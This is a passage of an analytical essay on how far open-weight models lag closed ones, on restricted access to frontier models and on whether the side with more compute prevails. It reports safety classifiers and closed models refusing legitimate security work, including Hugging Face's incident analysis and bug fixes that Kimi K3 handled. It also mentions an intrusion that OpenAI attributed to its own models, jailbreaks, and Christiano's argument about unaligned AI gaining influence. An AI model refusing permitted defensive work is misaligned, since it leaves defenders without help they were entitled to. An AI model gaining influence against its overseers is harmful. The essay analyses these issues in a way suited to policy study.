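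| Source | Date (2026) | Metric | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | ECI | Best open model, average over all days since January | 4 months (6 on best estimates) |
| yaroslavvb | June | Intelligence Index v4.1 | GLM-5.2 at release | 3.4 months |
| Dborin | June | 18 Artificial Analysis measures | Average across measures | Just under 5 months |
| AISI | July | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against earlier closed models | 4–7 months |
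| Cloutier and colleagues | August | Different tests for each era | Time to match the era's first closed model | Halves with each era |
| Epoch AI | September | Furniture assembly | Open against closed models | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December | Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| Raschka | December | Progress Index | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |

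### Why the results differ

Even for a single model, the measured lag depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by 3.4 months on a general index, four months on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on a long simulated attack. Developers of open models seem to have concentrated on the coding tasks that many benchmarks contain, so a general index with a lot of coding will give a short lag. Anyone assessing how dangerous an open model is in a particular field needs the lag for that field.

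Open models also tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public questions. Epoch AI therefore warns that its four-month estimate of the gap may be too low. On the other hand, testers may underestimate open models. AISI did not specially adapt its set-up to them, and thinks it slightly underestimated what they can do.

The lag also depends on which date counts as an open model's release. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service on 24 October, eleven days before it released the weights. The lag is 53 days measured to the October launch and 64 days measured to the release of the weights in November. The October date is the right one for a business that buys access, and the November date is right for someone who wants to remove the model's safeguards or run it where nobody can monitor its use.

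Hardware adds a further delay for some users. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes in the usual format and about 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, far more than a home computer can handle. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A hobbyist's lag can therefore be several times that of a company with its own servers.

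As Raschka points out, closed developers may have reached these scores privately before releasing their models. If Anthropic had been using Fable 5.1 internally for two months before its release, the 64-day gap would be about four months. Moonshot must also have had its model for some time before release, so comparing the two companies would require both starting dates, and neither is public.

### How new tests widened the gap at Artificial Analysis

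In July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, three points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By early December, its successor, K3.1 Pro, trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Artificial Analysis had replaced many of the index's tests between the two dates.

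In September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a science exam that had become too easy, from its index and added AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects with private test material. It also gave private tests more weight "to prevent gaming". A further update added AutomationBench-AA, which tests how well models operate simulated business software on tasks developers haven't seen. This raised the weight of tests with private tasks or answers above 40%. Version 5 of the index completed the overhaul that autumn.

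The gap widened when the questions became private, as we would expect if open developers had been tuning their models to public questions. But the new tests are also harder, which could also explain the wider gap, because easy tests hide differences between good models by letting them all score near the top. On GPQA Diamond, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 94.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 93.9%, so the test can't separate them, regardless of whether either model has seen the questions.

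We can partly check which explanation fits. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reprints Moonshot's own comparison, which includes six of the nine tests in the new index. Multiplying each difference by the weight in Artificial Analysis' methodology gives the number of index points by which Kimi trails Opus 5.5 because of that test:

| Test | Weight | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Points behind Opus 5.5 |
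|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 39.4 | 60.9 | 65.8 | 2.2 |
| AA-Briefcase (Elo) | 15% | 1678 | 1803 | 1569 | 0.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 | 0.1 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 73.3 | 69.5 | 68.5 | −0.2 |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 34.6 | 30.6 | 34.2 | −0.2 |

Two tests that together carry a quarter of the weight account for about six points, or half of the reported gap. One consists of scientific computing tasks and the other, HLE-Diamond, of very hard exam questions, which are public. Kimi does much better on the two tests that Artificial Analysis made private. It beats both rivals on AutomationBench-AA and beats GPT-6 Astra on AA-Briefcase, so secret questions can't fully explain the wider gap. The other three tests could change this conclusion, and Moonshot may not have tested its rivals under the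 conditions that Artificial Analysis uses.

The main objection to the new index is that its choice of tests may be misleading. For example, it uses HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam on which Kimi is 26 percentage points behind Astra. On the full exam, Kimi is only 2.5 points behind. An index that used the full exam would show a smaller gap, and neither version is obviously the correct measure of general capability.

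The Progress Index also suggests that Moonshot didn't lose ground between July and November. On that scale, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. The quadrupling of the gap on the Intelligence Index is therefore probably due mostly to a change in what that index measures. The Progress Index isn't neutral, though, because it also draws on older tests that developers have had time to prepare for.

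Despite Kimi's win on AutomationBench-AA, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked 13th overall on the Agent Arena leaderboard after more than 17,500 sessions, though it was first among open-weight models. The company Arena runs the leaderboard and estimates how much each model improves real users' sessions from signs such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. A business automating routine office software may find Kimi as good as anything on sale, but a laboratory with hard scientific problems would find the best closed models much better.

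### Open weights, countries and companies

The gap between open and closed models is different from the gap between China and the United States, though people often treat them as the same. On Raschka's figures for 3 December, the best Chinese open model was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American open model was 177 days behind. China was about three months ahead of the United States in open weights, while an American company had the best model overall.

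China's best models are often open, so the gap between open and closed models may be nearly the same as the gap between China and the United States. In April, the open model Kimi K2.6 had a higher ECI than Qwen 3.6 Plus (149.1), which Alibaba offered only as a service. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla estimate that compares Chinese open models with the American frontier, so the number combines both gaps.

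Some of the gap between open and closed models comes from commercial or safety decisions. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Two days later it released the closed GPT-5, which scores 150.0. OpenAI made both models, so the nine-point difference can't be due to a lack of know-how or chips. Epoch AI lists about 13 times as much training compute for GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. OpenAI could have released a stronger open model and chose not to. The gap could shrink or grow suddenly if a leading company changed its policy.

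The best closed model beats the best open one, but not every closed model from a rich American company does. On the Intelligence Index, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 57, behind Anthropic (60) and OpenAI (59) but ahead of xAI's Grok 4.5 (54) and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 (51). Between early June and mid-July 2026, the number of companies with a model above 50 rose from two to six.

The top three companies, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were separated by two points on the new index in the autumn. That gap hardly matters for the balance of power among them.

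### What a few months are worth

To compare a lag with the effect of compute, we have to convert it into capability. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has been rising by about 14 to 15 points a year, so a four-month lag corresponds to about five points. But the gap Epoch AI measured directly for the first five months of 2026 averaged eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The four-month figure is shorter because it counts near-ties as ties. Using the stricter lag of six months, which equals about seven points, removes most of the mismatch.

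Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If ten times the training compute adds about 10 points, as it did on average for the Llama models, an eight-point gap is equivalent to having about a sixth of the training compute with the same methods. An actor could obtain the extra compute, but only the largest actors could do so quickly.

How much a lag of this size matters depends on how fast the relevant ability grows. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every d months, a closed model that is L months ahead can finish tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as the open model can. If the doubling time is a year, a four-month lag means a difference of about 1.3 times, which few people would notice. If the doubling time is four months, the same lag means the closed model can finish tasks twice as long, and a seven-month lag means more than three times as long.

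Progress also comes in jumps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2, released two months later, matched models from before those advances. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, found that it was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was in a similar position in the autumn. It scored 20.7 on ExploitGym, a test of writing exploits, against 42.4 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Moonshot's table.

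The weaker model may be much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, though repeated attempts don't help with a step the model can't do.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare. For this to work, they have to find and fix weaknesses within those months, and the fixes have to reach users. In October Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3, though six to seven months behind on hacking, could turn published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

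## Who can use the strongest models

Researchers usually measure how far other models lag behind a closed model from the day its developer releases it. The developer has the model before then, and some customers get access later or never.

For almost three weeks in June 2026, no customer could use Claude Fable 5, although it could have topped a ranking of released models. Anthropic released it on 9 June and claimed that it beat OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models on all benchmarks, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Three days later the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains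 that the company cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Customers got the model back on 1 July.

### Models that only the developer uses

A developer can use a new model as soon as training ends. In October 2026, OpenAI published more than 300 mathematical results that it credits to an internal model, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*. Mathematicians could read the results but couldn't give the model their own problems.

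On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the company credits the results to unreleased Claude models. The main result is a quantum algorithm that in theory solves some of the mathematical problems behind two encryption standards faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much longer than anyone uses. At real key lengths it is far slower than existing methods, so Anthropic sees no practical threat.

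Two days later, the US signals-intelligence agency NSA and two other government bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, backed the government's call to replace vulnerable encryption faster. The government didn't name the companies or models involved in the discoveries, so we can't tell whether they came from a restricted model. Anthropic's lattice results did come from one, but they don't weaken encryption at the key lengths people use, so the government may have meant other discoveries.

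Access can also differ among a developer's own staff. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* adds that OpenAI reportedly restricted this work to a "need to know" basis rather than ending it. OpenAI has not confirmed the report.

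In the toy formula, an internal model raises e for its developer and for nobody else, and comparisons of released models don't show it.

### Selected partners

A developer can offer a model to a few partners before selling it to the public. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, one of the models behind that spring's jump in AI hacking ability. In June, Anthropic replaced it with Mythos 5 for members of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives strong models to organisations doing defensive security work.

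The public got the same underlying model on the same day under the name Fable 5, with stronger safeguards. Anthropic has kept this arrangement since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, as two configurations of one model. At launch only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). By late November security teams could apply for its successor, Mythos 5.2, through a verification programme.

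| Date (2026) | General public | Selected organisations |
|---|---|---|
| April | Nothing from this line | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Fable 5 suspended | Mythos 5 suspended |
| 26 June | Fable 5 suspended | US government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 restored | Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 for certain US organisations |
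| Late November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 by application |

The public therefore waited about two months for a model of the Mythos class, and still can't use its full hacking ability.

OpenAI has faced similar limits. Sobhan reports that the US government asked it to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. OpenAI also seems to have a separate version of its current model for security work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the company's models with GPT-6 Astra on most tests but with "GPT-6 Cyber" on a hacking test.

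### One model with different safeguards

A weaker model answers some of the requests that customers send to Fable. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange for signs of dangerous use, and Anthropic's software reroutes the request when a classifier is triggered. Axios reported that certain Fable 5 requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation went to Claude Opus 4.8. With Fable 5.2, flagged security requests still go to Opus 4.8, but flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5.

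How much a Fable customer loses therefore depends on the field. On a scientific computing benchmark, Anthropic reports nearly equal scores, 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. On its two hacking tests, it reports only the Mythos scores, 76.3% and 89.6%. If a Fable customer's security request triggers the classifier, the answer comes from a model that was already available in June.

Newer models can quickly overtake a restricted one. Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% on the first of those hacking tests, while Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. Ordinary customers have the safeguards on, but security teams can apply to use Opus 5.5's advanced cyber abilities. An approved team can therefore now use a model that scores higher on this test than the one Anthropic reserved for a few organisations in September.

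Anthropic's classifiers also block many requests that it believes are probably harmless, and they block a much wider range of these for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This is a precaution against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that get past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, so blocking some harmless behaviours makes it more likely that a successful jailbreak unlocks something harmless.

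When attackers send only a tiny share of security requests, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks will come from legitimate users. As a made-up example, suppose a model receives 100,000 security requests, of which 100 are malicious, and the classifier blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 5% of the legitimate ones. It would block 99 malicious requests and 4,995 legitimate ones.

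### How Hugging Face investigated an attack

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. The company wanted to use AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what had happened and which credentials the intruder had touched. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first tried leading closed models through their developers' services. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack material, and the safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

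The closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own hardware, so no attack data or stolen credentials left the company. The work took hours instead of the usual days.

OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not released. Hugging Face was therefore investigating an intrusion carried out partly by a model it could not buy, using an open model that AISI had placed four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

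GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse logs, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw in well-tested software. Its success here doesn't mean defenders can generally do without the best closed models. Hugging Face says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose and test, before an attack, a capable model they can run themselves. That is practical for a company with chips and AI engineers, but much harder for a small hospital. A hospital might do better to apply for verified access in advance, since it can't wait for approval during an attack.

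### Exclusion by country

After the June suspension, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations and was still negotiating with the government over other domestic and international partners. So a foreign bank could be a trusted member of Project Glasswing and still have to wait for access. Chinese companies can't buy Claude from Anthropic.

In late July the White House also hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, according to the Japanese technology site @IT, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Within about a week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models. Google and OpenAI signed a day after the letter appeared, but Anthropic did not sign at first.

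Such a ban would affect many businesses. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, Chinese models' share of the tokens used by companies rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Anyone who already has the weights can ignore a ban or a licence, and criminals probably would. Alibaba, for example, allows wide use of a version of Qwen 3.8-Max with 27 billion parameters but restricts commercial use of the version with 2.4 trillion. Legal limits on open weights can therefore leave defenders that obey them, such as hospitals, with worse models than the extortion gangs that ignore them.

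### Prices and usage limits

The price of a given level of capability is falling. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, performed about as well on Artificial Analysis' index as Opus 4.8, which was available in June. Kimi K3 cost about half as much as Opus 4.8 and a third as much as Fable 5, according to RedMonk in @IT.

Even the best models have become cheaper per token. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. In Anthropic's comparison, the newer model also scores higher on every test with results for both, including a coding benchmark where it scored 49.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 32.4%.

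But the cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and the newest models can use many more tokens. If the price falls by 20% but the task uses ten times as many tokens, it costs eight times as much. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are copies of itself or other models that each do part of the job. If a thousand subagents each write a million tokens at Fable's price, the output alone costs $40,000. Fast mode is up to 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much, so the same output would cost $80,000.

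A large bank could spend that on an urgent security problem, but a small charity probably couldn't. The charity would lose little on short tasks, but might not be able to finish long ones.

Subscribers face usage limits as well as prices. For one week after Fable 5 came back in July, Anthropic let customers on most paid plans use up to half of their weekly allowance on it. After that, they had to pay for it with usage credits.

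### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Someone who downloads an open model can use it without a provider's usage limits, country restrictions or classifiers, but needs enough memory to hold it. The memory for the weights alone is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, as many as K3.1 Pro. Using fewer bits for each saves memory, usually with some loss of quality. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and the newer B300 has 288, which gives these minimum numbers of chips:

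| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | H100 chips | B300 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 TB | 70 | 20 |
| 8 | 2.8 TB | 35 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.4 TB | 18 | 5 |

The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and data-centre servers usually hold eight chips. So in practice, the 4-bit version would need three H100 servers or one B300 server, and the 16-bit version at least nine H100 servers or three B300 servers.

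RedMonk considers K3 too large to run locally, which is true for a home or a small office. Renting the hardware is easier. Assuming for illustration that a B300 rents for $5 an hour, an eight-chip server costs $960 a day, or about $350,000 a year. A criminal group could run K3 for a week for less than $7,000. The hardware requirement would stop most hobbyists, but not an organised group with a particular target.

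A computer with less memory can read the weights from a disk as needed, but this is very slow. Suppose the model is a mixture of experts that uses 2% of its weights, or 28 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, for each token, and the disk delivers 10 gigabytes a second. Each token then takes 2.8 seconds, and an answer of 10,000 tokens takes nearly eight hours.

Smaller open models need much less memory. A commenter under Hugging Face's disclosure claimed that GLM-5.2 runs on four Sparks, Nvidia's desktop AI computers with 128 gigabytes of memory each. K3's 4-bit weights alone would fill eleven Sparks.

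Users may also have to wait for the weights. @IT reports RedMonk's finding that Chinese developers usually release them 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often take more than 100 days.

Open weights bring e closer to equal for everyone who can run the model, but they don't make C equal.

### Should developers restrict access?

Developers restrict models mainly because some users would do serious harm with them. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 is capable enough in security, biology and chemistry that someone could misuse it for far-reaching cyberattacks or bioweapons. Hosting a model also lets the developer improve its safeguards after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, whereas a developer can't recall downloaded weights.

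Restriction probably won't keep these abilities from attackers for long. The security news site CyberScoop reports that the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand expect advanced hacking capabilities like those of Fable 5 and Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for security work, to become widely available within the year despite the developers' restrictions. If they are right, defenders who have the restricted models get a few months' head start.

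David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, objects that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he cited 15 critical security bugs that Kimi K3 fixed after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to.

The dispute behind the June export controls supports his view for routine work. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic nevertheless trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and admits that it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Blocking the technique has little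 direct benefit, because attackers could have done the same work with another model. The block would mainly serve as part of the safety margin against more serious jailbreaks.

Sacks' argument doesn't apply to things that only the best closed models can do. On the exploit-writing test ExploitGym, for instance, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about half as high as GPT-6 Astra. A sensible policy would consider how much a model adds to what attackers can already get. Anthropic's draft framework for judging jailbreaks takes a similar approach. It scores each jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker can use it, and how easy it is to discover.

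Restricting the strongest model can help or hurt defenders, depending on what the excluded defenders use instead. Suppose defenders have ten times the attackers' compute, and the restricted model does three times as much security work per operation as the best open one. If everyone can use the restricted model, the defenders' advantage is 10 to 1. If only defenders with a fifth of the defensive compute get access, and everyone else uses the open model, the advantage rises to 14 to 1, because defenders do 2 × 3 + 8 × 1 = 14 units of work for every unit the attackers do. If the excluded defenders have no usable model, the advantage falls to 6 to 1, which is worse than giving everyone access. Hugging Face avoided being left without a usable model because it could run GLM-5.2.

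Restricting access also lets a few companies and one government decide who can defend themselves with the best tools. The June order cut off every customer at once. Anthropic has since promised the US government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. It also wants a durable, transparent process for government involvement in releases, so that defenders can rely on their access. Such a process would make sudden cut-offs less likely, but foreign customers would still depend on US government decisions.

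Secrecy about what internal models discover raises a similar problem. Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, said Anthropic had little reason to keep its lattice results secret for so long because they had no immediate implications for online security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*. Anthropic could reply that it first had to test whether the results could lead to a practical attack. If they had led to one, it would have needed time to warn the companies that would have to replace the encryption.

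The developer can't know how much time it has, because someone else may find the same weakness. The Free Press Journal reports that researchers at the security firm Calif recently used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of the web. The security company Wiz found the same flaws separately. PHP's developers released emergency patches on 21 October, and some organisations took their sites offline as attempts to exploit the flaws surged.

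## Whether the side with more compute prevails

If everyone runs equally good models, differences in power come from differences in compute. Barak's defenders are then safe if they have most of the compute and if that is enough to prevail.

### Who has the compute

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures AI chips in Nvidia H100 equivalents, based on their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of that computing power, and Google alone owned about 25%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The five companies' share had risen from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

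Much of this compute works for somebody other than its owner. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, while many of Google's and Meta's chips choose advertisements and posts instead of running frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the largest developers used in December 2025:

| Developer | Millions of H100s (median) | 90% interval |
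|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Owners probably had about 16 million of the 20 million running by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so these five developers used a little under 40% of the running total. OpenAI used the most, about 11%.

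The United States has far more AI compute than any other country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Chinese companies owned only about 5% at the end of 2025, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and puts the total at about 2.8 million H100s, or roughly an eighth of the world's supply, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Smuggling accounts for a lot of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100s' worth of chips into China by the end of 2025, but the true number could be less than half or more than double that.

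These totals go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the chips sold in 2026 will probably add more capacity than all the chips sold before. Arithmetic speed is also an imperfect measure of how much work a chip can do, because running agents also depends on memory and communication between chips. By a measure that includes these, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Two owners with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore be able to run quite different numbers of agents.

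### Equal models with unequal compute

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but a hospital that buys three H100 servers to run it has 24 chips. Google has over 200,000 times as much compute. The hospital may do nearly as well as Google on one urgent task, but not on thousands. Giving everyone the same model would therefore still leave most AI power with a few companies and the governments that can give them orders.

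The hospital could rent more chips in an emergency, but only if their owner agrees. The owner can also withdraw a rented chip, while the user decides what it does and a government can make rules for both. The user's decisions matter most in peacetime, but the chip's location may matter more in a serious conflict, which would favour the United States even over its own AI companies.

In his July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak also warns that a few people with the most advanced models might gain strong advantages over everyone else, and that unequal compute could become unequal political power. He wants oversight bodies, the press and ordinary citizens to have strong AI systems as well. His argument about attackers works best if trustworthy actors hold nearly all the compute, but the fewer they are, the more depends on their staying trustworthy.

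### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gives a reason to think that a small group with clever plans usually couldn't end up with more than its share of power. The name comes from a game theory argument that the second player in Hex can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy.

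Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group can copy whatever the AI does, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people together keep 99%. Christiano takes this argument from the researcher Jessica Taylor. The argument requires that for any plan an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a matching plan. People must also be able to decide later how to use their influence, since they don't yet know what they will want.

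Copying is easiest when the plan is to gather resources. If an unaligned AI can make money by trading shares, an aligned AI can make the same trades and put the money in somebody else's account. Christiano lists eleven ways in which copying could fail:

| Exception | Why people might fail to match the AI | Christiano's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Developers can build capable AIs but can't make them serve human goals | The most important exception |
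| Changing values | Later generations use the influence for different ends | Worries him much less than other changes in values |
| Institutions | Companies and bureaucracies pursue aims of their own | A real problem, but less serious than AI alignment |
| Human fragility | People need to stay alive, so an AI can threaten them with a plague | Extreme protection could work, but people would hate it |
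| Manipulation | A rival changes what people want, and so what their AIs do | Isolation would help, but people may refuse it |
| Uneven persuasion | Some values are easier to spread than others | More important than fragility |
| Bargaining | A small group threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half | Could be a big problem |
| Recklessness | Some profitable plans risk a catastrophe that cautious people won't accept | Probably not a big problem |
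| Coordination | AIs with simple, explicit goals find it easier to join forces | Probably manageable |
| Simulations | The best plan may be different if our civilisation is a simulation | Doesn't clearly break the assumption |
| Other preferences | People also spend resources on things besides long-run influence | Probably a small effect |

As an example of the last exception, suppose an AI with 1% of the resources spends all of them on gaining influence, while people spend a tenth of theirs. The AI then spends 1 unit against their 9.9 and gets about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano suggests that a majority could recover some of the lost influence, for example by taxing those who save.

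Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to act on. The 23 readers who answered a poll on the post were more doubtful, giving a median probability of 28% that it is a good enough approximation. Wei Dai, whom Christiano credits with two of the exceptions, objected in the comments that people may not understand a subtle plan well enough to copy it, and that an AI that respects its user's mistakes would do worse than one that doesn't. Christiano replied that the user needn't understand the plan, and could ask an aligned AI for influence to use later and let the AI work out how to get it.

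For Barak's purposes, the assumption understates a majority's advantage, because the majority doesn't have to copy a minority's plans. As Christiano points out, it can also forbid them and shut down the AI that is carrying them out. But the assumption overstates the majority's protection against a group that only wants to cause damage. It concerns who gains influence in the long run, and such a group doesn't need influence. Copying a plan to release a virus wouldn't help anyone defend against it.

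### Attack may be cheaper than defence

To illustrate his vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a few common materials. Almost everyone would want to prevent explosions, but outnumbering the rest would make little difference. Similarly, Michael Nielsen thinks the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it gives and the way it lowers the barriers to dangerous technologies, whether or not a system ever goes rogue.

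Barak replies that defence may take much more work than attack, but not infinitely more. If defence takes k times as much work as attack, and work is proportional to compute, defenders need more than k/(k + 1) of all the compute. That is about 91% for k = 10, 99% for k = 100, and 99.9% for k = 1,000. Defence is possible in principle at any finite ratio, but some ratios would require a larger share than defenders could plausibly hold.

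Commenters on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argued that k might be well over 100 for mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Antibiotics might keep people alive, but there is no obvious way to protect wild plants and crops. Barak answered that he isn't a biologist and isn't sure that intelligence is what either side lacks. If it isn't, more compute might not help either side.

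In his essay on 2030, Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Companies neglect security partly because programmers who fix flaws could be building features instead, and this matters less as AI makes programming cheaper. AI may also make it practical to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, which is called formal verification. Barak is less sure which side AI will favor in biological attacks. He sees refusals by AI models as a way to gain time for earlier detection of outbreaks, faster vaccines, better protective equipment and checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

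Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), argue that the balance also depends on how much both sides invest. In their models, equal increases on both sides help the attacker at low levels of investment and the defender at high levels. A simple example with software shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker can use the flaws it finds and the defender misses, which on average is

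100 × p × (1 − p)

If p is 10%, the attacker has 9 usable flaws. At 50% it has 25, at 90% it has 9 again, and at 99% it has about one. Better AI on both sides would first make the program less secure and then much more secure.

Now give the defender more compute. Suppose an actor that spends x on the search finds each flaw with probability 1 − e^(−x), so that extra effort finds fewer and fewer new flaws. If the attacker spends a and the defender spends R times as much, the number of usable flaws is

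100 × (1 − e^(−a)) × e^(−Ra)

For any R, there is a level of a at which the attacker does best:

| Defender's effort relative to the attacker's | Usable flaws at the attacker's best level | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25 | Nearly 100% |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 97% |
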